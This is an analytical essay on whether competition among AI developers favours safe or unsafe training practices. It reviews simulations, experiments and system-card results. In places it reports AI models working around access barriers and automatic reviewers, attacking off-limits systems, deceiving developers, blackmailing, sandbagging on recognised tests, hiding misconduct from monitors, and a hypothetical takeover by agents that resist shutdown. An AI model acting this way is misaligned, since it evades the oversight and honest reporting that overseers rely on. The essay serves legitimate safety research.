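Pope also expects safety methods to keep working when other parts of a training recipe change. He lists eight such methods, including RLHF, and 11 technical advances, such as more efficient ways of training on many chips, and predicts that none of the 88 combinations would fail badly. A new network design might require a team to find new settings for RLHF, but not to abandon it. If so, developers could adopt a faster recipe without giving up a safety practice, and neither would spread by displacing the other. Pope makes an exception for methods that rely on the details of a model's internal structure. He also regards training on AI-written data as riskier than changing the network design, because models get most of their values from their data.

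Pope called for someone to test this prediction by picking combinations at random and measuring how much less effective the safety method becomes. The test would take fairly little extra work for a developer that already runs ablations.

### Learning good conduct, and keeping it

Even if selection favours good conduct, a fast-improving model might reach new and dangerous situations before it has learned to behave well in them. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to study this by modelling copies of an AI agent that must choose between completing a task and obeying a rule. An assistant might have to decide, for example, whether to send someone a confidential document. In each round, the environment rewards either the task or the rule, and it rewards the same choice for every copy. Each copy that made the rewarded choice leaves m successors, and the others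 leave none.

If a share f of the copies does the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability p, the population's long-run growth rate is

ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

A population's long-run growth rate is highest when the share of its members that do the task equals the share of rounds in which the environment rewards the task. Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of rounds and following the rule in the rest. A population that always does the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. After 100 rounds, 80 of which reward the task, a population split 80/20 between doing the task and following the rule would be about 85 times as large as one that started at the same size but was split 90/10.

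Selection in this model therefore produces whatever balance between finishing tasks and following rules the judges reward. If people never reward breaking a certain rule, the fastest-growing population never breaks it, which is what optimists hope for. But the fastest-growing population always does the task, even when that breaks the rule, if an automatic scorer checks only whether the agent finished.

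Brennan and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. The first always does the task. The second gives the task and the rule fixed weights. If it gives the task's value any weight, it will break any rule for a valuable enough task. The third learns from experience how often each choice earns a reward in each situation. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when people give the rewards.

In a simulated world with 144 situations, the learning agent overtook the best agent with fixed weights after about 1,260 rounds, or roughly nine encounters with each situation. Doubling the number of situations roughly doubles the learning agent's remaining shortfall after long experience. This supports the worry about speed, because a more capable model meets more kinds of situations. The simplest version of the learning agent has only its starting assumption to use in a situation it has never met,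 and in the main simulation that assumption was an even chance of breaking the rule.

Pope would answer that training a model to act a certain way also makes it do so in similar circumstances. Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks suggest that this depends on how the network was trained. The researchers gave each network two numbers, for the value of the task and the importance of the rule, and later tested it with tasks worth up to twice as much as any in training. In a situation where people never reward breaking the rule, networks that had learned to predict people's rewards broke it 8% or 9% of the time at the highest value. Networks trained by reinforcement to repeat their own rewarded choices broke it 69% or 83% of the time, depending on whether they had kept rehearsing old examples. Yet these networks had never broken the rule at the values used in training,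 so a developer who tested only those values would have seen no violations.

Good conduct can also wear off. Brennan and colleagues calculated what happens when a learning agent that has always seen people reward compliance with a rule moves to training that rewards only the task. The table gives two counts of encounters with the same situation: how many it takes before the agent breaks the rule at least half the time, and how many before someone checking one decision per encounter is more likely than not to have seen a violation.

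| Earlier encounters that rewarded the rule | Until the agent breaks it half the time | Until a first violation is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

An agent with a hundred times as much good experience takes a hundred times as long to reverse, but only about nine times as long to commit its first violation. Good experience protects an agent less if the agent gives more weight to recent experience. Under one such forgetting rule, the agent reverses within seven encounters, no matter how long it behaved well before.

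The networks showed the same pattern. Those trained to predict rewards encountered each situation about 139 times under human rewards, then went through task-only training. One kept training on its whole history and broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 more encounters. Those that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four more encounters.

These were tiny networks, and nobody has yet shown that language models behave this way. The model also assumes that agents cannot fool their judges or ask for clarification. Still, developers already use the potentially harmful order of training. Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, went through preference training before RL with automatic scoring. Brennan and colleagues recommend that later training either keep rewarding good conduct or leave the learned conduct unchanged. DeepSeek did something like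 the first with R1, whose last stage of training also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

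## The case that selection favours unsafe practices

Brennan and colleagues recommend rewarding good conduct through every later stage of training. This takes time and computing power, so a rival that skips it can launch sooner. Pessimists conclude that careful practices will lose ground even if every developer wants a safe model. The clearest account of how this could happen comes from research on scientists, most of whom are likewise honest and under pressure to compete.

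### Laboratories that publish more

In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) try to explain why poor research methods survive decades of criticism. Their main example is statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. In 1962 Jacob Cohen warned that most psychology studies had far too little power. Smaldino and McElreath combined 44 reviews of papers published between 1960 and 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved over the period.

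"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" argues that studies with low statistical power are cheap, so a laboratory can run many of them and publish the positive results. The laboratory's students learn the same methods and take them to their own laboratories. Poor methods can spread this way even if nobody cheats or knows that the methods are poor.

To check this reasoning, they simulated 100 laboratories. In each time step a laboratory may test a new hypothesis, and only one hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory's power, W, is the chance that it gets a positive result when the hypothesis is true. Its effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for rigour. Together these determine its false-positive rate, α, the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false:

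α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

In the model, a laboratory could have perfect power by declaring every hypothesis true, but its false-positive rate would also be 100%. More effort lowers the false-positive rate without lowering power, but it also slows the laboratory, whose chance of starting a study in any step is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e, where e is effort. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

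The laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, so α is 0.8 / (1 + 0.2 × 75), or 5%. The table applies the formulas to lower levels of effort at the same power.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

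The least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. Per 100 steps, it publishes more true findings, eight compared with five, but it also publishes 60 false ones.

After each step, the program picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then picks another ten and copies the one that has earned the most credit from publishing. The copy inherits its parent's methods, with occasional small random changes. Smaldino and McElreath ran the simulation 50 times, for a million steps each time. When they held power constant and let effort change, effort fell sharply and false findings became much more common. When they held effort constant and let power change, the laboratories ended up reporting every hypothesis as true.

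Replication, in which one laboratory repeats another's study, did not prevent the collapse, even though journals accepted every replication and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had earned for that finding. The share of studies that were replications gradually rose from 1% to about 8%, but effort fell much faster. When half of all studies had to be replications, effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

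This happens because the program copies winners, and winning depends partly on luck. With enough replication, careful laboratories earned more on average than careless ones, but the few careless laboratories that were never caught had the highest totals. If five of the ten laboratories in a sample are careless and each has a 20% chance of escaping detection, at least one will escape about two times in three, and it will probably be the one copied.

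Smaldino and McElreath don't claim that all science works this way. Careers also depend on the quality of a scientist's work and the respect of colleagues, and in some fields this may be enough to keep standards high. They also accept that their historical evidence is inconclusive, since some researchers may have deliberately chosen studies that needed few resources.

### How well the comparison fits AI

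The model is about publishing, but most of its parts have a rough equivalent in AI development.

| In the model | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | A team that trains models |
| Inherited methods | Recipes that spread through papers, open models and staff |
| Positive result | A decision that a model is good enough to launch |
| Power | The chance of approving a model that really is good |
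| Effort | Work on testing a model's behaviour and fixing its faults |
| False positive | Launching a model with a harmful fault |
| Replication | Outsiders testing the model again |
| Credit for publishing | Users, revenue and a place on the leaderboard |

A company that launches every model it trains never holds back a good one. Careful testing takes time and sometimes stops a launch that would have earned money.

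One weakness in the comparison between laboratories and AI developers is that most of the AI systems a company considers launching may be fit to launch, whereas nine in ten hypotheses in the model are false. A careless laboratory therefore gains mostly by publishing false results. If nine in ten AI systems were fit to launch, the same formulas would give the least careful developer only 1.7 times as many launches as the most careful one, and nearly all of that advantage would come from saving time. Selection would still favour carelessness, but much less strongly.

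In the model, a laboratory also gets as much credit for a false finding as for a true one. The comparison with AI developers therefore fits safety better than performance. If a developer wrongly believes that a recipe improves coding, its model will code no better, and its customers can notice. But if it wrongly believes that its model never lies about skipped tests, it may lose nothing.

In the model, effort always reduces output, but RLHF made GPT-3 both more useful and more truthful with little extra computing. The model also changes effort at random, with increases as likely as decreases, whereas engineers who copy a recipe often try to fix it, as Liu and colleagues did with GRPO. These fixes would appear in the transmission term of the Price equation, where they could offset the effect of selection.

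Only a few companies train the leading models, and they have gone through far fewer than a million rounds of copying one another's practices. With so few developers, one manager's decision to keep or drop a safety test could matter more than any slow trend.

### Hendrycks's argument about control

People stay in charge of the laboratories in that model, but Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favour AI systems that act with little human intervention, until people can no longer control them.

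He begins with ordinary business decisions. A company gives AI agents more of its work because they are cheaper than staff. At first, people check the agents' work. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, the company drops the checks to save money. It also replaces detailed instructions with broad goals, such as planning a new marketing campaign. To reach such goals, an agent may need a bank account, control over other agents, or the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to work this way lose business to those that accept it.

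Competition weakens the restrictions on AI agents. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught. The less restricted agent may seldom break the law, but it will do better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices, so other companies will copy it. Agents that are hard to remove also last longer, because a company is more willing to switch off a system that nothing else depends on. An agent that only seems useful can spread as easily as a useful one if customers cannot tell the difference.

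In the last step, AI systems take over developing new AI systems. People have less influence over each generation, and new generations arrive much faster. By then, power grids and financial systems may depend on agents that resist being switched off, which would make it very hard for people to take back control.

This seriously challenges Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding, because in Hendrycks's account the breeders give up control when it becomes too expensive to keep. But the account depends on harm staying rare or hidden while people are still checking. If a company catches an agent breaking the law, it has a good reason to keep the checks. Weak restrictions also pay only where the expected fines are smaller than the profits, and governments can change that. Hendrycks presents the story as hypothetical and speculative, and he proposes remedies, including limits on what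 AI systems may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, intentionally or not, and he says this often includes taking over a person's job. Evidence that AI systems are replacing workers therefore doesn't show that deceptive systems are replacing honest ones.

Hendrycks's best historical evidence concerns training methods. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger, but its moves were harder to explain. Large language models then picked up abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

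Nearly all developers gave up methods they could inspect in return for better performance. That supports the pessimists, because inspection is one way to find a harmful recipe before it spreads. It is weaker evidence that the newer methods make systems behave less safely. Deep Blue could not help anyone build a bomb, but that was because it could only play chess. Hendrycks also asserts that the desire for performance outweighs the commercial reasons for making models safe, but measures neither.

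### Choosing models with an imperfect test

A developer might try to avoid this by testing models for good behaviour and copying only those that pass. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) examines what happens if the test is imperfect.

Each model in the simulation has a set of "beliefs", pieces of information that affect its behaviour. Every belief has a signal, which is its effect on the test score, and a value, which is its real effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. The correlation between signal and value, ρ, measures the quality of the test. A model's chance of being copied rises with e^(βF), where F is its test score and β is how heavily developers rely on the test. The value of a model's beliefs does not directly affect its chance of being copied.

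In the simplest version, signals and values follow bell curves centred on zero. The share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This is 25% for a useless test (ρ = 0), about 10% for a good one (ρ = 0.8) and 0% for a perfect one (ρ = 1). After repeated rounds of copying with the useless test, the share averaged 35% over 50 runs.

The average value of the models' beliefs stayed close to zero, so the models had not become more harmful overall. The test had removed beliefs with bad signals, whether or not they did harm, so a larger share of the remaining harm came from beliefs that passed. A developer could not have seen this in the scores, because the average final score was about 0.4 for every quality of test, from useless to perfect.

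Eicher then drew beliefs from three groups (beneficial, roughly neutral and deceptive) and let copied models acquire new ones at random. These mutations might correspond to fine-tuning or a new mixture of training data in AI development. With strong selection, adding them raised the average test score from 0.70 to 0.96. The average value was slightly negative under weak selection and a little lower under strong selection. That difference was too small to mean much alone, but the much higher scores clearly did not come with better behaviour.

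Better tests helped, but not always on their own. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly lowered the models' average value. Making the test track value more closely over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores. When Eicher combined both changes with mutation, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points and average value rose. Eicher writes in the conclusion that test scores also improved, but the results show no significant change.

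Eicher trained no language models for this study and chose the correlation between signal and value by hand. For real developers, that correlation is the main thing we would want to know. In the simulation, harm cannot reduce a model's chance of being copied, so the effects of angry customers, lawsuits and regulators are left out. Eicher suggests adding heavy penalties for very harmful beliefs. Without them, the study can show how an imperfect test hides harm, but not how much harm would survive in a market where people react to it. Real developers also rely heavily on tests of ability, which may track good behaviour less closely than a test designed to measure it.

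### People playing a race

Unlike simulated laboratories, people change their methods in response to a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play as competing technology companies.

In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

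Only players who won or tied could lose all their points. Their chance of doing so was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

The size of the prize makes caution hard to sustain. In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, even in the group with the 90% maximum, while the other gets fewer than nine.

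After the first round, players chose Unsafe an average of 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, that people would be more cautious at 90% than at 60% and that a player's general taste for risk would affect how often he or she chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted.

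They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and found that the rival's last move mattered most. If a player had just chosen Safe and the race was about even, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This link was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others.

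The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is less solid. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for players' first moves, and not significant (p = 0.11) in one that didn't. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those in the lead were instead estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. So falling behind may lead cautious players to take risks, but the experiment doesn't show that it has this effect on players in general.

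The study also doesn't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition, because every player had a rival. To measure that, Fernández Domingos and Han would have needed a group that played alone, or one with a smaller prize for winning. The game also told players which choice was unsafe, while a real company often has to find that out. No customer or bystander could get hurt, so the game doesn't show whether players would take more risks if others bore the harm, or fewer because they were reluctant to hurt them. The study has some evidence that people match a rival's risky choices, which could spread an unsafe practice through an industry long before any careful company went out of business.

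### When careful work pays for itself

*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) shows that the collapse of effort in Smaldino and McElreath's model depends on an assumption about what effort does. In that model, effort prevents false positives, but these earn as much credit as true positives, so a laboratory gains nothing from being careful unless someone replicates its work.

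Stewart and Plotkin let effort also improve the choice of what to test. A laboratory that reads widely and works out a theory before running an experiment is more likely to pick a true hypothesis:

P(true) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

Here b₀ is the chance of picking a true hypothesis with minimum effort (e = 1), and b₁ is the highest chance that effort can bring. If b₀ is 1% and b₁ is 25%, an effort of 2 gives a 13% chance and an effort of 10 gives about 23%.

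One study simulated 100 laboratories 1,000 times in each of three situations. Effort collapsed both when every hypothesis had a 1% chance of being true and when every hypothesis had a 25% chance. Effort rose and false positives stayed rare only when laboratories had to work to raise that chance from 1% towards 25%.

A laboratory in this last situation publishes less if it becomes slightly less careful, because it picks more false hypotheses but still tests them well enough to reject most of them. If effort takes as much time as in the earlier model, never causes a true result to be missed, and can reduce false positives to 4% at best, the formulas give about 21 papers per 100 steps at an effort of 7 and about 19 at an effort of 2. At an effort of 1, however, the laboratory declares every hypothesis true and publishes 100.

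The careful outcome is stable only against small changes. Methods in Stewart and Plotkin's simulations change in small steps, so a careful population rarely discovers how successful complete carelessness would be. AI developers can take much larger steps. A company can cancel all its safety tests in one meeting, or copy the training recipe of a rival that never ran any. Stewart and Plotkin also warn that any field that reaches the careless outcome will probably tend to stay there.

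The careful outcome also requires effective methods. When hypotheses were at best 25% likely to be true and there was no replication, the careful outcome was possible only if diligent laboratories could get their false-positive rate down to about 8%. Replication sometimes made up for weaker methods or theory, but it could not sustain careful work by itself.

AI developers largely meet these conditions for performance. Full-sized training runs are expensive, and small trials help developers predict which recipes are likely to succeed. A developer that skipped this work would waste money on recipes that failed, and it could not pass off the resulting models as successes for long, because customers and rivals can test them.

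Safety work meets the conditions only when it also helps with something that gets a recipe copied, as RLHF did. Research into why a reward teaches a coding model to lie about its tests might meet them too, if it helps engineers design rewards that produce better code. But a company that investigates a form of deception its customers never notice may lose several weeks and gain no sales, much like a careful laboratory in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

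It is also unclear whether diligent developers could make false positives rare enough. Nobody has established how often even thorough testing would approve a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. If that rate is high, developers who put in extra effort will spend more time without reliably learning which recipes are safe.

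## Do capability scores and safety scores rise together?

Optimists predict that training recipes that make a model more capable also tend to make it safer, so a developer who selects for performance gets safety as well. Pessimists expect such recipes to tend to make models less safe, in which case selecting for performance does damage unless developers avoid harm strongly enough to offset it. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing recipes, but most of the evidence is about whether more capable finished models get better safety scores, which is much easier to check.

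### One capability score per model

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, suspected that companies could pass off ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that easy and hard benchmarks counted equally.

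They then reduced the 12 scores to one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. With only two benchmarks that rise together, each would get a weight of 1/√2. A model one standard deviation above average on one and two above on the other would score 3/√2, or about 2.1. In the study, a small Qwen model scored −7.56 and a large Mixtral model scored 4.85. The combined score captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' benchmark scores.

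Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, with higher scores meaning safer, and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one reverses the other. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 low.

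| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Telling right from wrong in everyday situations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that users prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Being as confident as its accuracy justifies (calibration error) | 0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
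| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. They also followed the amount of computing used in training (the correlation was 0.83 for TruthfulQA), so a developer could raise them just by training a larger model. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical, but they flattered users more and did worse in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may follow capability more closely than scores on tests of conduct do, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

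The result for weapons is true almost by definition, because greater knowledge of biology includes greater knowledge of dangerous biology. Such knowledge increases the damage a model can do if it misbehaves or helps a criminal, although having it is not harmful behaviour.

A single capability score also hides some differences between models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well. But it cites another analysis of nearly the same data that found a second pattern, common among Claude models, in which a model is strong at coding but weak at vision and maths.

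### Results from newer models

Those correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks again ranked the models in much the same order. Safety benchmarks often ranked them differently, even when meant to test the same thing. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively, than with one another. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

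Models may not have a single quality called safety that could rise with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying score explained only 47% of the differences between models, and three together explained 77%. Strictness in refusing harmful requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness but strongly related to refusing harmless requests that look harmful, so a developer could improve one of the two refusal scores by making the other worse.

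*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that capability predicted agents' success at tasks but not good conduct. Among about 20 models released in 2024 and 2025, those with higher scores on two knowledge tests completed more retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60). They were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between test scores and safety), and about as likely as the others to resist jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for safety in the fictional scenarios and 0.34 for jailbreak resistance, but either change could be due to chance.

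Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can easily mislead. Among their first seven models, the ones better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between users' ratings of models and the models' safety in its tests of agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were both rated highly, but Gemini was among the least safe models and Claude was safer than most of its highly rated rivals. Tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 were more favourable to the view that safety rises with capability. According to VentureBeat, models trained to reason resisted jailbreaks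 better than general chat models.

### Developers' comparisons of successive models

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests and let readers compare it with the same company's previous model. Recent comparisons are mostly encouraging. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was more capable than Opus 4.5 and misbehaved about as rarely overall, though some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most respects, including sycophancy, but Anthropic rated it below the company's more capable Opus and Mythos models. So the bad trend in sycophancy that Ren and colleagues found is not inevitable.

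OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the largest improvements. The table shows how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, misbehaved in tests designed to provoke misconduct.

| Misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get past an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
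| Causing an unauthorised or harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have trained on them. But the company had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and had changed the pretraining data and the rewards to improve conduct. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests while handling harmful ones more safely. These results show that a company can make a more capable model behave better through deliberate effort, but not that the extra capability caused the improvement.

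A test by the UK AI Security Institute was less reassuring. It gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled out using it. For example, it wrote malicious code for an outside open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). The system card gives no rate for Sol, Astra's predecessor, on this test, so the figures don't show whether Astra did better or worse.

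A model can also misbehave less often and still be more dangerous. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, says Anthropic considered Mythos the best-aligned model it had released, but also the one likely to pose the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour. Mythos rarely misbehaved, but it could do more harm when it did.

### Two readings of a high correlation

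A safety score may rise with capability because capability makes models safer. A model that knows more medicine, for instance, should give less dangerous medical advice. But the score may instead rise because the test measures capability rather than safety.

The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, shows how this can happen. It is the average squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right a share p of the time, it equals

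(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures whether confidence matches accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but its stated confidence is always 80%. Its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another model is right 60% of the time and its stated confidence is always 60%. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, yet its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, which is much worse. Across the models Ren and colleagues tested, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. When they measured only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

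BBQ, a test of social bias, may have a similar problem. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result companies publish when they launch a model.

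Poor ability can also make a model look safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails is scored as safer than one that succeeds. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score and the second-worst score on a hard science test. Its low ability may partly explain its safety score.

One way to decide between the two readings is to check whether tests of the same trait agree with one another more than with capability tests. Safety tests often fail this check, partly because of how researchers score them. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that use another model to grade answers resemble one another more than benchmarks meant to test the same trait do.

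Models that did less harm on AgentHarm also resisted jailbreaks better on a separate test. The correlation was 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for differences in knowledge. This suggests that models differ in their willingness to help with harmful requests, and that knowledge does not explain the difference. The result is little evidence about other traits, such as honesty about their own work.

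### Why models cannot stand in for practices

Even with a perfect safety test, comparing models would not be the same as comparing training recipes. Suppose a small developer and a large one both adopt a new reward that raises capability by five points and lowers safety by three.

| Model | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer, old reward | 50 | 60 |
| Small developer, new reward | 55 | 57 |
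| Large developer, old reward | 80 | 85 |
| Large developer, new reward | 85 | 82 |

Across these four models, capability and safety have an ordinary correlation of 0.96, even though the new reward made both developers' models less safe. The correlation is high because the large developer has more chips and a bigger safety team, so its models score higher on both measures.

Real developers differ in this way. Wang and colleagues compared models from several companies after allowing for capability. The company that made a model accounted for about a third of the remaining differences in blackmail and leaking, and for more than half in resistance to jailbreaks. These shares are rough because the comparison included only a few models from each company.

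Training a model to chat may harm its calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy, even though capability in general does not. In Ren and colleagues' data, chat models' calibration errors were 11.5% larger on average than those of base models, but more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly better calibrated.

A fair test of a practice compares two models trained from the same starting point, one with the practice and one without, using equal computing and equal effort in choosing settings. Liao, Taori and colleagues, in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 surveys of machine learning research and found many comparisons that lacked such controls. Some apparent gains almost vanished once researchers gave every method the same network and computing budget for tuning. Melis and colleagues similarly traced apparent gains to better-chosen settings. Without these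 controls, a developer could credit a new reward with a safety gain that came from a better base model.

The developer should also repeat both training runs with different random starts, since results vary by chance, and try more than one model size. Comparing rates of rare harms takes many test sessions. If one model lies about its work in 3% of sessions and the other in 1%, testing each for 100 sessions would find lies in about three sessions for the first and one for the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 sessions each, the expected counts are 30 and 10, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

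InstructGPT came fairly close to this design, because OpenAI started from GPT-3 and compared the results with it. But it tested only one practice. Estimating the overall effect of choosing practices by performance would take controlled tests of a representative sample of the practices developers adopted for that reason. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep holding the model constant once a safety score becomes popular, because improving capability is an easier way to raise the score. They prefer benchmarks designed to remove the effect of capability, like the separate measure of calibration.

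### Does a safety score predict behaviour in use?

A model can score high on some safety benchmarks without having learned anything useful. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each one is unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A developer choosing training practices by that score could end up with a model that labels everything unsafe.

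A better test uses the work people give a model. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Sol and Astra each produce that step. Another model simulated the software tools. An automatic monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without permission, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

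These tasks are much closer to real use than exam questions are, but OpenAI's staff are not typical customers. The monitor also judged misconduct by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than earlier models' reasoning did. Some of the fall could therefore be due to misconduct that the monitor missed.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The ability to recognise tests is known as evaluation awareness. Suppose two models misbehave in 4% of real sessions and 4% of tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they do recognise. If one recognises 10% of tests and the other 50%, their measured rates will be 3.6% and 2%. The second model will look safer, although customers would see no difference. If more capable models are better at recognising tests, safety scores can rise with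 capability while behaviour in use stays the same.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, some forms of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to results quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising the test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed such signs, but a model can recognise a test without its reasoning showing this.

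Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across all of Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo had only three days to test, and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

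A model that suspects it is being tested can also look less safe than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets because it believed they were not real. The Institute could not yet tell how much this mattered. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

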